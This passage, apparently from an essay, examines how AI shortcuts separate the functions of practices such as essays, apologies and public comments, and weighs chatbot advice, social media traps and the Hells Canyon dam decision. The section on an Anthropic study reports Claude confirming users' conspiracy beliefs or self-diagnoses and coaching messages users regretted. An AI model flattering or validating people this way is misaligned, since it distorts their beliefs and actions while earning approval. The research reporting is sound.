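In February 2023, Peabody College at Vanderbilt University emailed condolences to its students after a shooting at Michigan State University. A note in the email disclosed that staff had written it with the help of ChatGPT, and students were upset. They had nothing to infer or learn from the email, and its wording may have been suitable. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour suggest that the students had expected someone to give the deaths personal attention. The email is a small example of a loss that the students would probably not have noticed without the note, and their reaction is evidence of what people would mind if they were informed.

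Apologies are more complicated because several people may need them for different purposes. According to Futurism's *Show Remorse*, a woman in New Zealand who had pleaded guilty to arson sent one apology letter to the judge and another for the victims. ABA Journal's *Judge skeptical over remorse of defendant who used AI* reports that Judge Tom Gilbert asked two AI tools to draft a letter expressing remorse and concluded from the results that AI had written hers. This made him question her remorse, which a judge has to assess from the evidence in order to pass sentence. But the letter did not prove that she felt no remorse, since a person who is sorry may write badly and want help.

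Writing an apology can also make an offender think about what she did to other people, and victims may consider it an apology only if she chose the words herself. Better evidence of remorse, such as an interview with a psychologist, would let the judge assess her remorse but would give the victims nothing.

An Arizona judge responded quite differently to an AI-generated video in which a man killed in a road-rage incident appeared to forgive his shooter. ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing* quotes Judge Todd Lang as saying, "I felt like that was genuine." He thought it matched what he had heard about the victim's character. Everyone knew that the dead man had not made the video, so it could not mislead the court in the way the New Zealand letters might have. But it was evidence only of what people who knew him believed he would have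 said. Forgiving is also an act, and nobody else can do it for him by predicting his words.

A dispute about US internet regulation raised the same issue before generative AI. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments as it reconsidered its rules on net neutrality (the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike), and it received millions of automated ones. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour explain that if the agency wants only information and arguments, automated comments do little harm beyond the extra work of handling them. But if a comment also shows that a citizen cared enough to write, software that files comments in people's names destroys that evidence. Even if an AI system could predict exactly what a citizen would have written, the citizen would not have taken part.

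### Which functions institutions repair

Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour call it second-order decoupling when a shortcut separates functions that one practice used to serve together. An institution then has to choose which functions to restore, whether or not it realises it. They expect institutions to favour functions whose value is easy to see, whose loss people feel immediately, or whose defenders have power. Markers, employers and judges urgently need new evidence because they have to keep making decisions, while students who fail to develop an ability may not know they have anything to ask for.

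They also expect some institutions to redefine a practice as nothing more than its output. They borrow an example from the philosopher Albert Borgmann, who wrote in 1984 about central heating replacing the hearth. A household with a hearth chopped wood, tended the fire and gathered around it. Once radiators provided the warmth, all this looked like an inefficient way to heat a house. Similarly, a hospital that regards doctors' notes as paperwork will welcome AI that writes them. But writing a note can make a trainee doctor combine scattered information and commit to a diagnosis.

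The difficulty of checking can lead to the same result. A journal that can't tell how much of a paper AI wrote may decide to judge only the paper's contribution. Because its editors couldn't find out whether the authors had done the thinking, they would have come to hold that the authors didn't need to.

The response of English universities partly fits these predictions. In November 2026, the regulator, the Office for Students, published a study with the charity Advance HE. According to McVitty (2026), in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI*, the study drew on more than 300 people from at least 127 institutions. McVitty notes that the accompanying guidance assumes that secure assessment, which keeps AI out, is likely to be the best way to verify students' knowledge and skills. Another report on British higher education, *The perfect storm*, describes the problem as pressure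 on assessment "as a means of evidencing learning". Both are mainly about evidence, which is natural because degrees are worth little if employers stop trusting them.

But regulators and teachers still care about what students learn from doing the work. The exams regulator Ofqual, in its *Senior leadership team briefing pack* (2026) for schools, warned about meaningless grades and also wrote, "When AI does the work, students don't learn." Emily Hammer, at the University of Pennsylvania, pairs oral exams with written papers. She told Gecker that she does this because students are "losing skills", not to prevent cheating. When England's regulator recommended secure assessment, Rust (2026) argued in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater* that universities should not respond by scrapping coursework.

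Richard Borcherds, a mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley, has given up homework as evidence of what students know so that it can still serve as practice. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Berkley Professor stops grading homework over AI* that Borcherds now gives credit for homework handed in on time, whether or not the answers are right. He thinks that grading for correctness gives students a huge incentive to use AI and penalises honest students. His scheme removes that incentive but gives students no new reason to do the work, and he admits that it is "not a very good system".

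Journalists and commentators chose these examples, so the examples do not show how common each response is. A better test of Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour's claim would be to take all the courses that introduced oral exams and count how many still require students to write, and how many give them time and feedback for it.

Written reasons in law may be more vulnerable to AI than essays. A judge's written decision is evidence that the judge considered both sides' arguments, and having to write it can make the judge think harder. It also has authority only because the judge issued it through the proper procedure. Under a doctrine called hard look review, US government agencies must give courts detailed reasons for their regulations. One theory is that this forces officials to deliberate. Another is that officials will go to the trouble only for a policy they value highly, so a thorough record shows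 the court how much they value it. A record that AI can draft in an afternoon serves neither purpose. A court could instead look at how much political capital the agency has used on the policy, which might show commitment but wouldn't require anyone to think through the reasons.

Mathematicians have defended the less visible purposes of their work more openly. In September 2026, as AI systems began to solve famous open problems, more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a statement. They called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. The mathematician Terence Tao explained that this had rarely needed saying because the goals of mathematics used to advance together, so progress on one could stand in for progress on the rest. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour point out that Fields Medallists have an authority that most people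 who bear such losses lack.

### Goods that only participants recognize

Even an institution that wanted to protect every function might be unable to identify them. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave a reason in *After Virtue* (1981). He imagined teaching chess to a bright seven-year-old who has no interest in the game but loves candy. The child gets candy for playing once a week and more for winning. As long as the child wants only the candy, it makes sense to cheat whenever it will work. MacIntyre hoped that the child would eventually find other reasons to play, such as the particular kinds of analytical skill and strategic imagination that chess involves. A child who cheats after that misses what makes the game worth playing.

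Candy is an external good of chess because people can get it in other ways. Internal goods are available only by playing chess or a very similar game. MacIntyre held that people can recognize these goods only by taking part, and he concluded that those who lack that experience are not competent to judge them.

Grades and certificates are external goods of essay writing, and AI lets students get them without doing the writing. Working out what one thinks by writing it down is plausibly an internal good. Before AI, a student who started out writing for grades might have come to enjoy this. A student who starts with AI may never come to enjoy it, and would then sincerely describe essays as a slow way to get a grade.

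This makes the practice hard to measure from outside. An evaluator can count grades, hours and later earnings, but these are all external goods. The evaluator could ask the participants instead, but they have reasons to exaggerate. Lecturers' jobs may depend on the essay, and the people who care most about something good can be especially prone to imagine its decline, as keen readers were about children's enjoyment of reading. If only participants can judge a practice, nobody independent can check what they say.

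MacIntyre's claim may be too strong. Schmer-Galunder describes the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's work on cockfights in Bali, where a man might bet a large part of his yearly income, at even odds, on a clearly weaker bird. He would seem irrational from the bets alone, but Geertz found that the betting was about loyalty and saving face. Geertz was an outsider too, and he learned this by watching closely and talking to people, although such fieldwork usually takes one to three years. His account does not show that cockfighting should continue, since the birds still die. MacIntyre himself accepted that some practices might be evil, so finding an internal good does not settle whether to keep the practice.

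A graduate who hated essays at first, came to value them and now works in an unrelated job is a better witness than most participants, because she has little to gain from defending essays. She may also be able to describe their value in a way that others can test. If she says that writing often changed her mind, a university could ask students for their conclusion before they start an essay and compare it with the one they hand in. If, say, 40% of those who wrote alone changed their conclusion but only 10% of those who used AI did, an evaluator who had never written an essay could see that something had changed. The figure would still be a proxy, and students would soon learn to change their conclusions if they got marks for it.

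### Keeping what exists

Even if the department does all this and finds that a new exercise is slightly better than the essay by every standard anyone can name, it may still have reason to keep the essay. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011) that people have reason to keep a valuable thing that already exists, even if they could replace it with something somewhat more valuable. Someone who only wants to maximise value cares about a thing only for the amount of value it has, and would replace it whenever something better was available. Cohen thought that valuing a thing also means wanting that particular thing to last, just as most people would rather keep an old friend than exchange them for a slightly better one.

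Cohen thought a much better replacement could outweigh this reason, and as a socialist he had no wish to conserve injustice. His argument also covers only things that are valuable in themselves. Anna uses the essay only as evidence of what Leila knows, so she has no reason to keep it once she has better evidence. Boris can use Cohen's argument only if he thinks working out an argument in prose is worth doing for its own sake, apart from any abilities it builds. Carla can use it most directly, but keeping essays on the syllabus would not preserve what she values if students paste in AI's answers.

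Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord are suspicious of such attachments. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), they discuss status quo bias, an unjustified preference for a state of affairs because it is the present one. In an experiment they cite, students received either a mug or a chocolate bar and could then swap. About 90% of each group kept what they had, although there was no reason to expect the two groups' tastes to differ.

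Their test applies when someone objects to changing a quantity in one direction. They ask whether changing it in the opposite direction would also be bad. If so, the objector should explain why the present amount is the best, or at least why moving away from it would do harm. An objector who can't explain this is probably biased.

Suppose students in the history department write 12 essays a year without AI, and Boris objects to cutting this to six. If he says 24 would also be worse than 12, he may have a good explanation, for example that students would have no time left to read. But if the department settled on 12 because that was all the lecturers had time to mark, there is no reason to think 12 is best for learning. The right number could be higher, especially if AI can now give useful feedback on drafts.

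Bostrom and Ord also have a stronger version, the double reversal test. Suppose AI reduces how much students write for themselves, and the department compensates with two hours of supervised writing a week. Later the AI tools disappear, and students go back to writing their own essays at home. If the lecturers would rather keep the supervised hours because students write better with the extra practice, then the hours would have been a good idea even before AI. That would mean the old amount of writing was too small and the lecturers were simply used to it.

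Someone who agrees with Cohen can fail these tests without having made a mistake. Carla might grant that another exercise would teach more and still want to keep essays, because she openly gives weight to what already exists. But she could no longer claim to be defending students' learning, and students could fairly ask how much they should give up for a tradition she values. Bostrom and Ord's test is the better guide to the formative function, which is about results. Cohen's argument has force where people value the essay itself, and it should probably be decisive only when the alternatives are close.

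The essay's history is also a reason not to treat it as permanent. Wright and Ji note that medieval students argued aloud in formal disputations long before university students wrote essays. Someone like Carla might have defended the disputation then for much the same reasons.

### Revising a practice on purpose

Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour accept that institutions may legitimately revise what they want from a practice. Anyone who claims a loss must explain why the old activity still matters now that an automated alternative exists. They borrow the philosopher Bernard Suits's comparison between someone who uses ropes, who has still climbed the mountain, and someone who arrives by helicopter, who has not. Whether AI is more like the ropes or the helicopter depends on the task, and the people who do the task may change which aids they accept. MacIntyre's theory also allows for this, because he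 thought that the goals of a practice change over its history.

One recent proposal would have universities award the mathematics PhD mainly for expertise that candidates demonstrate in a rigorous defence, even if AI had produced the results in their thesis. Students would still learn under supervision and examiners would still have evidence to assess, but the thesis would no longer have to be the candidate's own discovery. Because this change is explicit, supporters and opponents can at least see what they disagree about.

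Some universities have also made their choices explicit. According to *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026), the University of Bath requires each assessment either to take place in a closed setting without AI or to assume that students will use it. The closed assessments provide the evidence a degree depends on, and the others give students practice with tools they will need at work. Unaided writing could still disappear if the closed assessments were all short exams and the coursework all assumed AI. A provost quoted in *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) thinks that exams without technology are a poor test of students' skills. That may be true of the skills employers want, but it does not address Boris's reason for setting essays, which was never mainly to test students.

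Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour want people with a stake in a practice's less visible functions to have a real say in such decisions. Students are the obvious people to ask about the essay, and many in the English study worried about handing too much of their thinking to AI. But first-year students can't yet know what a few years of writing would do for them. A department could also consult recent graduates who wrote some essays alone and others with AI, while there still are some.

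## Chatbot advice and social media: approval at the time, regret afterwards

People who ask a chatbot for advice may change their minds about it within a day, whereas graduates looking back on their essays have had years to do so. Suppose Daniel has quarrelled with his sister and asks a chatbot what to say to her. It drafts a firm, fluent message, and he presses the thumbs-up button and sends it unchanged. The next morning he rereads the message and thinks it sounds nothing like him, but the company's records still show only the thumbs-up. The company won't learn that he changed his mind unless someone asks him again or he goes back and tells the chatbot.

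### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Some people do come back. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for cases like Daniel's in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's model Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic.

They consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Daniel's message may be an example of the third. Losing a skill does not count unless people need it to form accurate beliefs, make their own value judgements or act on their values, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered.

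A transcript rarely shows what a user truly values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment *potential*, or whether a conversation was the kind that could have these effects. One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger version rated the rest as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe" for each kind of potential. In Anthropic's example, a user with some general symptoms fears having a rare disease. The rating is "none" if Claude says that many conditions share those symptoms and suggests seeing a doctor, and "severe" if it confirms the user's diagnosis without caveats.

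| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Handing over value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Handing over value-laden actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

These rates are approximate. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure treats "moderate" and "severe" as agreement.

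About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those about health. The figure was below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations.

The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps them for longer. Moderate or severe potential became more common over the year and rose sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot fully explain the trend. But the mix of users who send in ratings may have changed. Models had also improved, so users may have sent fewer complaints about simple failures, which would leave personal conversations as a larger share of the sample.

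### Ratings at the time and after people had acted

For all three kinds, users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to conversations in general. But the thumbs-up rate was well below average when a conversation contained signs that the user had already acted against their own values or made a value judgement that was not really theirs.

The researchers' software grouped about 50 conversations in which users had messaged romantic interests, former partners or relatives with text that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it immediately. The software's summary includes phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

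The researchers compared different conversations and did not ask anyone to rate the same advice twice, so the data do not directly show that these users approved of the advice and then changed their minds. The low ratings are also partly a result of the method. The researchers used expressions of regret as one of the signs to identify these cases, and people who say they regret following advice are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. Someone who was glad they sent a drafted message would probably not be in this group. The study shows that some people regret what they did with Claude's help and that risky conversations get good ratings, but it does not show how often approval turns into regret.

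In contrast, most users who had acted on false beliefs still held them. Some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of a supposed conspiracy that Claude had confirmed. Such conversations got above-average ratings. If asked again a month later, these users would probably still approve, because they would not regret a mistake they had not discovered.

Since developers also train chatbots on people's preferences, Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into disempowering answers and had the model choose among several answers to each. The answers it chose were disempowering about as often as the full set of answers. It chose such answers less often than users' own ratings would suggest, but it did not reliably reject them.

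### What happens after the conversation

In 0.018% of conversations, or about 1 in 5,600, Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user had acted in a way their own values would not support. They think this is probably an underestimate, because many people who regret taking advice never tell the chatbot.

They also examined each conversation separately and did not follow users from one to the next. Such records cannot show whether Daniel and his sister made up, or whether he would have sent something worse without help. The records also cannot show that he now asks a chatbot about things he used to discuss with her, or what she thought of the message.

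Several experiments in 2026 filled some of these gaps by questioning the same people again later. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), 61.7% of people who had one session with a chatbot reported a sudden insight, compared with 19.3% of those who only answered survey questions. A week later, the figures among those who replied were 55.7% and 22.8%, so most of the difference remained.

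Enthusiasm faded more in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026). At first, people who had set goals with a chatbot were more willing to recommend the experience than a control group was, by 0.86 standard deviations, but two weeks later the difference was 0.32. By then they also felt no more accountable for their goals than people who had filled in a written questionnaire.

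*Tailored to you* (2026) asked about regret directly. Over several sessions, some participants used a chatbot that adapted to them and others one that did not. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they regretted their decisions or the information they had shared. This suggests that personalisation did not add much regret, but because both groups used a chatbot, the comparison can't show whether chatbot use itself caused any.

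In these experiments, approval weakened or held steady over a week or two, but it did not turn into regret. Two weeks or less may be too soon to judge advice about a marriage or a career. Lasting approval is also different from lasting benefit. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use that found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being.

### The price of quitting TikTok alone

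Even a carefully considered rating can mislead if it covers only the person's own use. A student may be right that she is better off on Instagram because everyone she knows uses it, but she might still prefer that none of them did.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) separated these two judgements in experiments with more than 1,000 American college students in 2023. They asked TikTok or Instagram users to value three situations, each lasting four weeks.

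First, they asked how much a student would have to be paid to deactivate her account while everyone else at her university kept theirs. Each student chose repeatedly between keeping her account and giving it up for a certain sum, which narrowed her price to a $20 range. The students knew that a computer would generate an offer for one randomly selected student, who would get that amount if it was higher than the price she had accepted. A student who exaggerated her price therefore risked missing an offer she would have liked. On average, TikTok users wanted $55 and Instagram users wanted $47.

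Next, the students imagined that the researchers had also offered to pay all the other participating students at their university to deactivate. The average prices fell to $39 and $37, since a platform is less useful when fewer friends are on it.

Finally, each student chose between everyone deactivating, including herself, and everyone staying on the platform. If she preferred that everyone deactivate, the researchers offered her a random amount of money to accept everyone staying, then raised or lowered the offer based on her answers to narrow down her price. On average, TikTok users would have given up $24 to get everyone off the platform, and Instagram users $6. The platform's presence on campus had a negative value for 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users. Non-users would have paid more, an average of $65 to have others quit TikTok and $39 to have them quit Instagram.

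Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. People use a product because others do, but would be better off if nobody did. The averages imply the following values for a user, where zero is the value of being on a campus where nobody uses the platform.

| Who uses the platform for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone | −$24 | −$6 |
| Everyone except her | −$79 | −$53 |
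| Only her | $39 | $37 |

The −$79 is the −$24 she already experiences minus the $55 she would need to be paid to quit alone. The usual way of valuing a free service uses only that $55 and counts it as a benefit, although it mostly reflects how unpleasant being left out would be.

The last row shows why an agreement to quit might not hold. If everyone else left TikTok, the average student would want to keep using it. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that students may enjoy being among the few with access to new trends.

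They repeated the experiment with navigation apps to check that students were not just expressing a general dislike of phones. Students placed a positive value on the existence of these apps, and only 5% would have preferred a world without them.

When the researchers asked the same question about social media, 57% of all participants said they would prefer a world without TikTok and 58% a world without Instagram. The researchers then asked users who said this why they still used the platform. Fear of missing out was the most common reason, given by 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users.

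The exact shares are less certain than the general pattern. Only 33% of TikTok users would have preferred a world without the platform, though 60% had put a negative value on its presence on campus. For Instagram users, the corresponding shares were 57% and 46%. One question is about the whole world and the other about four weeks at one university, but that does not explain why the first share was lower than the second for TikTok and higher for Instagram.

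Many users also declined to take part in the deactivation study. Among Instagram users who declined, 39% preferred a world without Instagram. Including them would lower the share of all Instagram users with that preference from 57% to a little under half.

### Four weeks without Facebook

The campus-wide deactivation never took place, because the researchers did not recruit enough students at any university. Participants had to imagine what it would be like. A deactivation experiment lets people experience being off a platform, although usually while their peers are still on it.

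Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, randomly assigned people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The people who deactivated it spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They reported greater well-being and became less politically polarised, but knew less about the news. Afterwards, they used Facebook much less than before and valued it less.

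The main reason to run an experiment in which people stop using a service is to see whether they value it less afterwards. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?*, the standard method valued four weeks of Facebook at $31 billion for 172 million users, or about $180 each. If people value the service less after trying life without it, their earlier price may have reflected habit or a poor idea of the alternative, which they now know better than people who have never stopped.

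The length of the break seems to matter. In a 2017 experiment, people who went without Facebook for only one week valued it more afterwards. They may have missed useful information, or a week may have been long enough to make them want Facebook but too short for the habit to weaken.

Habit seems to explain part of people's social media use. The Hamilton Project (2026) describes an experiment in which people paid to cut down on social media kept using it less after the payments ended. The researchers estimate that self-control problems, which habit makes worse, account for about a third of use.

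### Advisers, companions and the people around them

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, researchers asked representative samples of American adults how much they would have to be paid to give up tools such as ChatGPT and Claude for a month. The average rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026, and the median from $3.40 to $11.40. This is the same kind of question as the first one about TikTok. The amounts may have risen because chatbots became more useful, or because it became harder to be the only person in an office or class without one.

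Parents seem to feel such pressure. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 2,000 parents of teenagers on what they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription for their child. They would pay over 60% more if 80% of other teenagers in their area used AI than if 20% did. Some parents, chosen at random, also read about the Turkish maths experiment, in which students with an ordinary chatbot did worse on later exams. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on skills, but offered just as much for the subscription. They were also more likely to say they would prefer a world in which no students used AI (57%, compared with 44% of the other parents).

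A school that looked only at subscriptions would conclude that these parents wanted more AI. Asking them what they would choose for every child at once reveals a possible loss that no family can avoid by itself. Researchers could ask groups of friends the same kind of question about AI companions. Suppose Rosa's friends begin confiding in AI companions every evening and call her less often. Each friend may be satisfied, and no company's ratings include Rosa, because she doesn't have a companion. Researchers could ask each friend how much someone would have to pay them to stop for a month while the others continued, and then ask the whole group, including Rosa, how they would value everyone stopping together.

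The timing of such a study would affect its result. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) expect a platform's first users to be mostly people who benefit from it, and later users increasingly to join to avoid being left out. A survey of early users of AI companions might therefore find hardly anyone who wishes the product didn't exist.

Delayed ratings are better suited to AI advisers, because people can look back on a specific piece of advice and reconsider it. A company could ask Daniel a week later, and again after six months, whether he sent the message and whether he would send it again, then compare his answers with his original rating. This could reveal advice that pleased people but did not suit them. It would miss any false belief that Daniel still held, and any gradual change that he could not trace to one conversation.

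Stopping use for a while is a better way to look for gradual changes. After a month without an AI companion, Rosa's friends might find that they had stopped telling one another about their lives, and that they missed it. Someone who had given up an AI adviser might rediscover that she liked making her own decisions, or find out that she had been making them badly.

Researchers can also do the reverse and give people an AI adviser. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), whose title states its main result, includes a trial with 1,400 American adults. Some had 12 conversations over three weeks with a flattering, challenging or neutral AI, while others had none. The researchers asked whether the AI was helpful, how much time participants spent with other people and how satisfying they found that time. If they had asked only about satisfaction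 with the chatbot, they would have missed any loss in the participants' time with other people.

### When regret is cheap

People can say they regret using something, or wish it did not exist, without giving anything up. The parents, for example, offered real money for the subscription but expressed their wish for a world without AI in schools only on a survey. They may be trapped, or they may like the idea of a ban more than an actual one. A group of parents could test which is true by voting on a binding agreement for one term, with each parent giving up some money if it went ahead.

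The TikTok experiment is more convincing because it attached money to the wish. But any one student's choice was very unlikely to decide the outcome, and participants in the Instagram and navigation-app experiments estimated the chance of recruiting enough students at only about 45%. What people do after a break is harder to dismiss, because Facebook users who keep using it less when they are free to return are giving up something they could easily have.

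Regret can also be sincere and still have little to do with AI. Some of the Claude users' messages led to rejection, and people also regret messages they wrote themselves when those end badly. Researchers would need to know how often people regret similar messages written without help. If 20% of people regretted a message they drafted with AI and 18% regretted one they wrote alone, AI would explain very little of the regret. A lack of regret doesn't show that nothing was lost, either. Someone happy in a new relationship that began with a scripted message may be unable to wish the message away, just as parents cannot wish away the child they love.

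### When a break is too short

Four weeks is long enough to change a habit, but some effects of chatbot advice and companionship may take years to appear. A teenager who practises difficult conversations only with a chatbot companion may not notice the skills he lacks until he has to disagree with a colleague or comfort a child. A month without the companion would not teach him those skills, and might only make him lonely. He would then value the companion more than before, and researchers could easily mistake this for evidence that it had done him good.

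When one person takes a break, everyone else's habits also stay the same. If Rosa's friends stopped one at a time, each would find the others still busy with their companions and might conclude there was nothing to go back to. Having the whole group pause together would be a fairer test. It would also help to recruit people who adopted a companion recently and still have friendships to resume, and to question them again a year later. A break cannot return people who grew up with a companion to a way of living they have never known, so researchers would need to compare them with similar people who started later.

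## Hells Canyon: the value of keeping an irreversible choice open

Some choices, unlike a four-week break from Facebook, are permanent, and people often have to make them before they have the evidence to choose well. Economists developed a way to think about these choices in the 1960s and 1970s, during a dispute over a dam in Hells Canyon. The canyon, on the Snake River between Oregon and Idaho, is the deepest gorge in North America.

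Banzhaf (2016), in *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics*, tells the history. In 1957 four private utilities proposed a hydroelectric dam at a site called High Mountain Sheep. A public power agency and the Department of the Interior later put forward rival plans. In 1962 the Federal Power Commission, which licensed such dams, chose the utilities' plan. Stewart Udall, the Secretary of the Interior, took the Commission to court, arguing in part that his department's plan would better protect migrating fish. In 1967 the Supreme Court sent the case back and told the Commission to consider whether anyone should build a dam there at all.

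### What earlier calculations left out

The economist John Krutilla had already studied dams in the canyon. In a 1958 book, he and Otto Eckstein compared two rival plans by the power, flood control and navigation they would provide, and treated the appeal of wilderness as separate from economic efficiency. Krutilla later changed his mind. In "Conservation Reconsidered" (1967), he argued that people who value the mere existence of a unique place suffer a real loss if it is destroyed. An economist who leaves out that loss unintentionally favours the dam.

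Krutilla also gave two reasons why preservation deserved more weight than it got. The first is that flooding a canyon is irreversible, while preserving it leaves open the choice to dam it later. The second is that the dam should become less valuable as engineers find cheaper ways to generate electricity. The canyon should become more valuable as more people want to spend time in wild places, because nobody can make another one.

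Krutilla (1967) described how small decisions can add up to a large loss. Suppose most people want lakes for water-skiing and a minority wants white water for canoeing. If a public agency decides about one river at a time and always sides with the majority, the canoeists eventually have no rivers left, even though dividing the rivers proportionally would have left them some. Krutilla wanted agencies to consider all the rivers together. A way of working could disappear in the same way if each employer drops it separately for a good reason.

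### How much the canyon had to be worth

Krutilla testified before the Commission in 1969. The published analysis, *The Economics of Environmental Preservation* (Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti, 1972), begins with the dam's benefit, which was the money it would save compared with the cheapest other source of the same power. Economists usually calculated this saving for the year of construction and assumed it would last, but it shrinks as utilities replace old power stations with more efficient ones.

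Fisher and colleagues estimated that ignoring this exaggerated the dam's gross benefits by only 5% to 11%. But correcting the error cut the dam's net value by about half, because the alternative cost only slightly more than the dam. For example, if a dam's power costs 90 and the alternative costs 100, the dam saves 10, and making the alternative 5% cheaper cuts that saving to 5.

The canyon was harder to value, because nobody could put a price on everything in it. The researchers asked how much the canyon would have to be worth in the first year to match the dam. They assumed that the number of visits people wanted to make would grow by 10% a year at first, and the value of a visit by 5%. They also assumed that after 20 years the canyon would have as many visitors as it could take without spoiling the experience. They discounted future benefits at 9% a year, because money available now can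 earn a return.

On these assumptions, *Evaluating Benefits of Environmental Resources with Special Application to the Hells Canyon* (Krutilla and Cicchetti, 1972) puts the total present value of each dollar of first-year benefit from preserving the canyon at $172.35. The dam had a present value of $13.8 million, so preservation would need a first-year benefit of about $80,000 to match it ($13.8 million divided by $172.35).

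State wildlife agencies had surveyed the canyon's visitors. Fisher and colleagues gave each day of a visit a value, based on what was known about prices for private fishing and hunting rights.

| Use of the canyon | Days in first year | Value per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing and other recreation by the river | 84,000 | $5 | $420,000 |
| Big-game hunting | 7,000 | $25 | $175,000 |
| Bird hunting | 1,000 | $10 | $10,000 |
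| Hunting that would continue but be less enjoyable with a dam | 29,000 | $10 | $290,000 |
| Total | | | $895,000 |

A traditional analysis would have compared this $895,000 with the dam's average benefit of $2.9 million a year and clearly favored the dam. Under the new method, the canyon was worth 11 times as much as it needed to be to justify preserving it.

The daily values were judgements, but river recreation alone came to five times the required amount. With other plausible growth and discount rates, the required amount ranged from about $40,000 to $147,000. The result depends on the canyon becoming more valuable. If its value had stayed the same, it would have needed to be worth about $1.24 million a year, and the comparison would have favoured the dam. But a rough calculation suggests that steady growth of about 2.4% a year, much less than the researchers assumed for the early decades,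 would have been enough to favour the canyon.

Fisher and colleagues' forecast that electricity would keep getting cheaper soon looked doubtful, because the 1973 oil crisis pushed energy prices up sharply. Even if the dam had been worth twice their estimate, a first-year benefit of only about $160,000 would have been enough to justify preserving the canyon. They had also pointed out that people could revise a decision not to build if energy costs stopped falling.

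In the end, the decision was political. The Sierra Club and the Wilderness Society joined the governments of Washington, Oregon and Idaho in opposing the dam (Bailey, 2017), and Congress passed a bill to prohibit it. According to Cannon's White House memo, *S. 322* (1975), the Federal Power Commission still wanted to make the final decision itself and recommended that President Gerald Ford reject the bill. Ford signed it as *Public Law 94-199* (U.S. Congress, 1975), which made the canyon a national recreation area. It is unclear how much the economists' calculation influenced the outcome.

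Their method could be useful for decisions about AI, because an institution can often estimate what a new tool would save. Suppose a university department could save £60,000 a year by dropping supervised essays for 600 students. It would only have to judge whether the essays are worth more than £100 a year to each student, without putting an exact price on them.

However, Krutilla's reason for expecting the older good to become more valuable may not apply to everything students get from essays. No power station could replace the canyon, but AI may come to supply some of these benefits, such as detailed feedback. His reasoning applies only to what AI cannot supply, such as the student's own practice in thinking.

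### The gain from waiting to learn

The Hells Canyon calculation relied on forecasts and assigned no value to the chance to learn whether they were right. Krutilla and Cicchetti left this value out because preserving the canyon was already worth more than developing it. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed how to include it, and Michael Hanemann later simplified the model. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) gives a short derivation.

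Arrow and Fisher called the gain from waiting to learn quasi-option value. Many economists now call it option value, but OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains that economists also use that term for an adjustment for the risk aversion of people who do not know whether they will want a good later. The gain from waiting to learn does not depend on risk aversion.

Suppose a company is deciding whether to close a training scheme in which new staff learn the work without AI. Once the last people who can teach it have left, nobody can restart the scheme. The company already knows what it would gain from closing or keeping the scheme in the first of two periods. In the second period, closing it frees resources worth D. If the scheme still exists then, it is worth P, which nobody knows yet. E is the expected value, the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities.

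| Choice now | Expected value in the second period |
|---|---|
| Close the scheme | E[D] |
| Keep it, but learn nothing before deciding again | The larger of E[P] and E[D] |
| Keep it, and learn P before deciding again | E[the larger of P and D] |

Option value is the difference between the last two rows:

Option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

This value can't be negative, because if the company learns P, it can still do whatever it would have done without knowing P, and it will do something else only when that is better.

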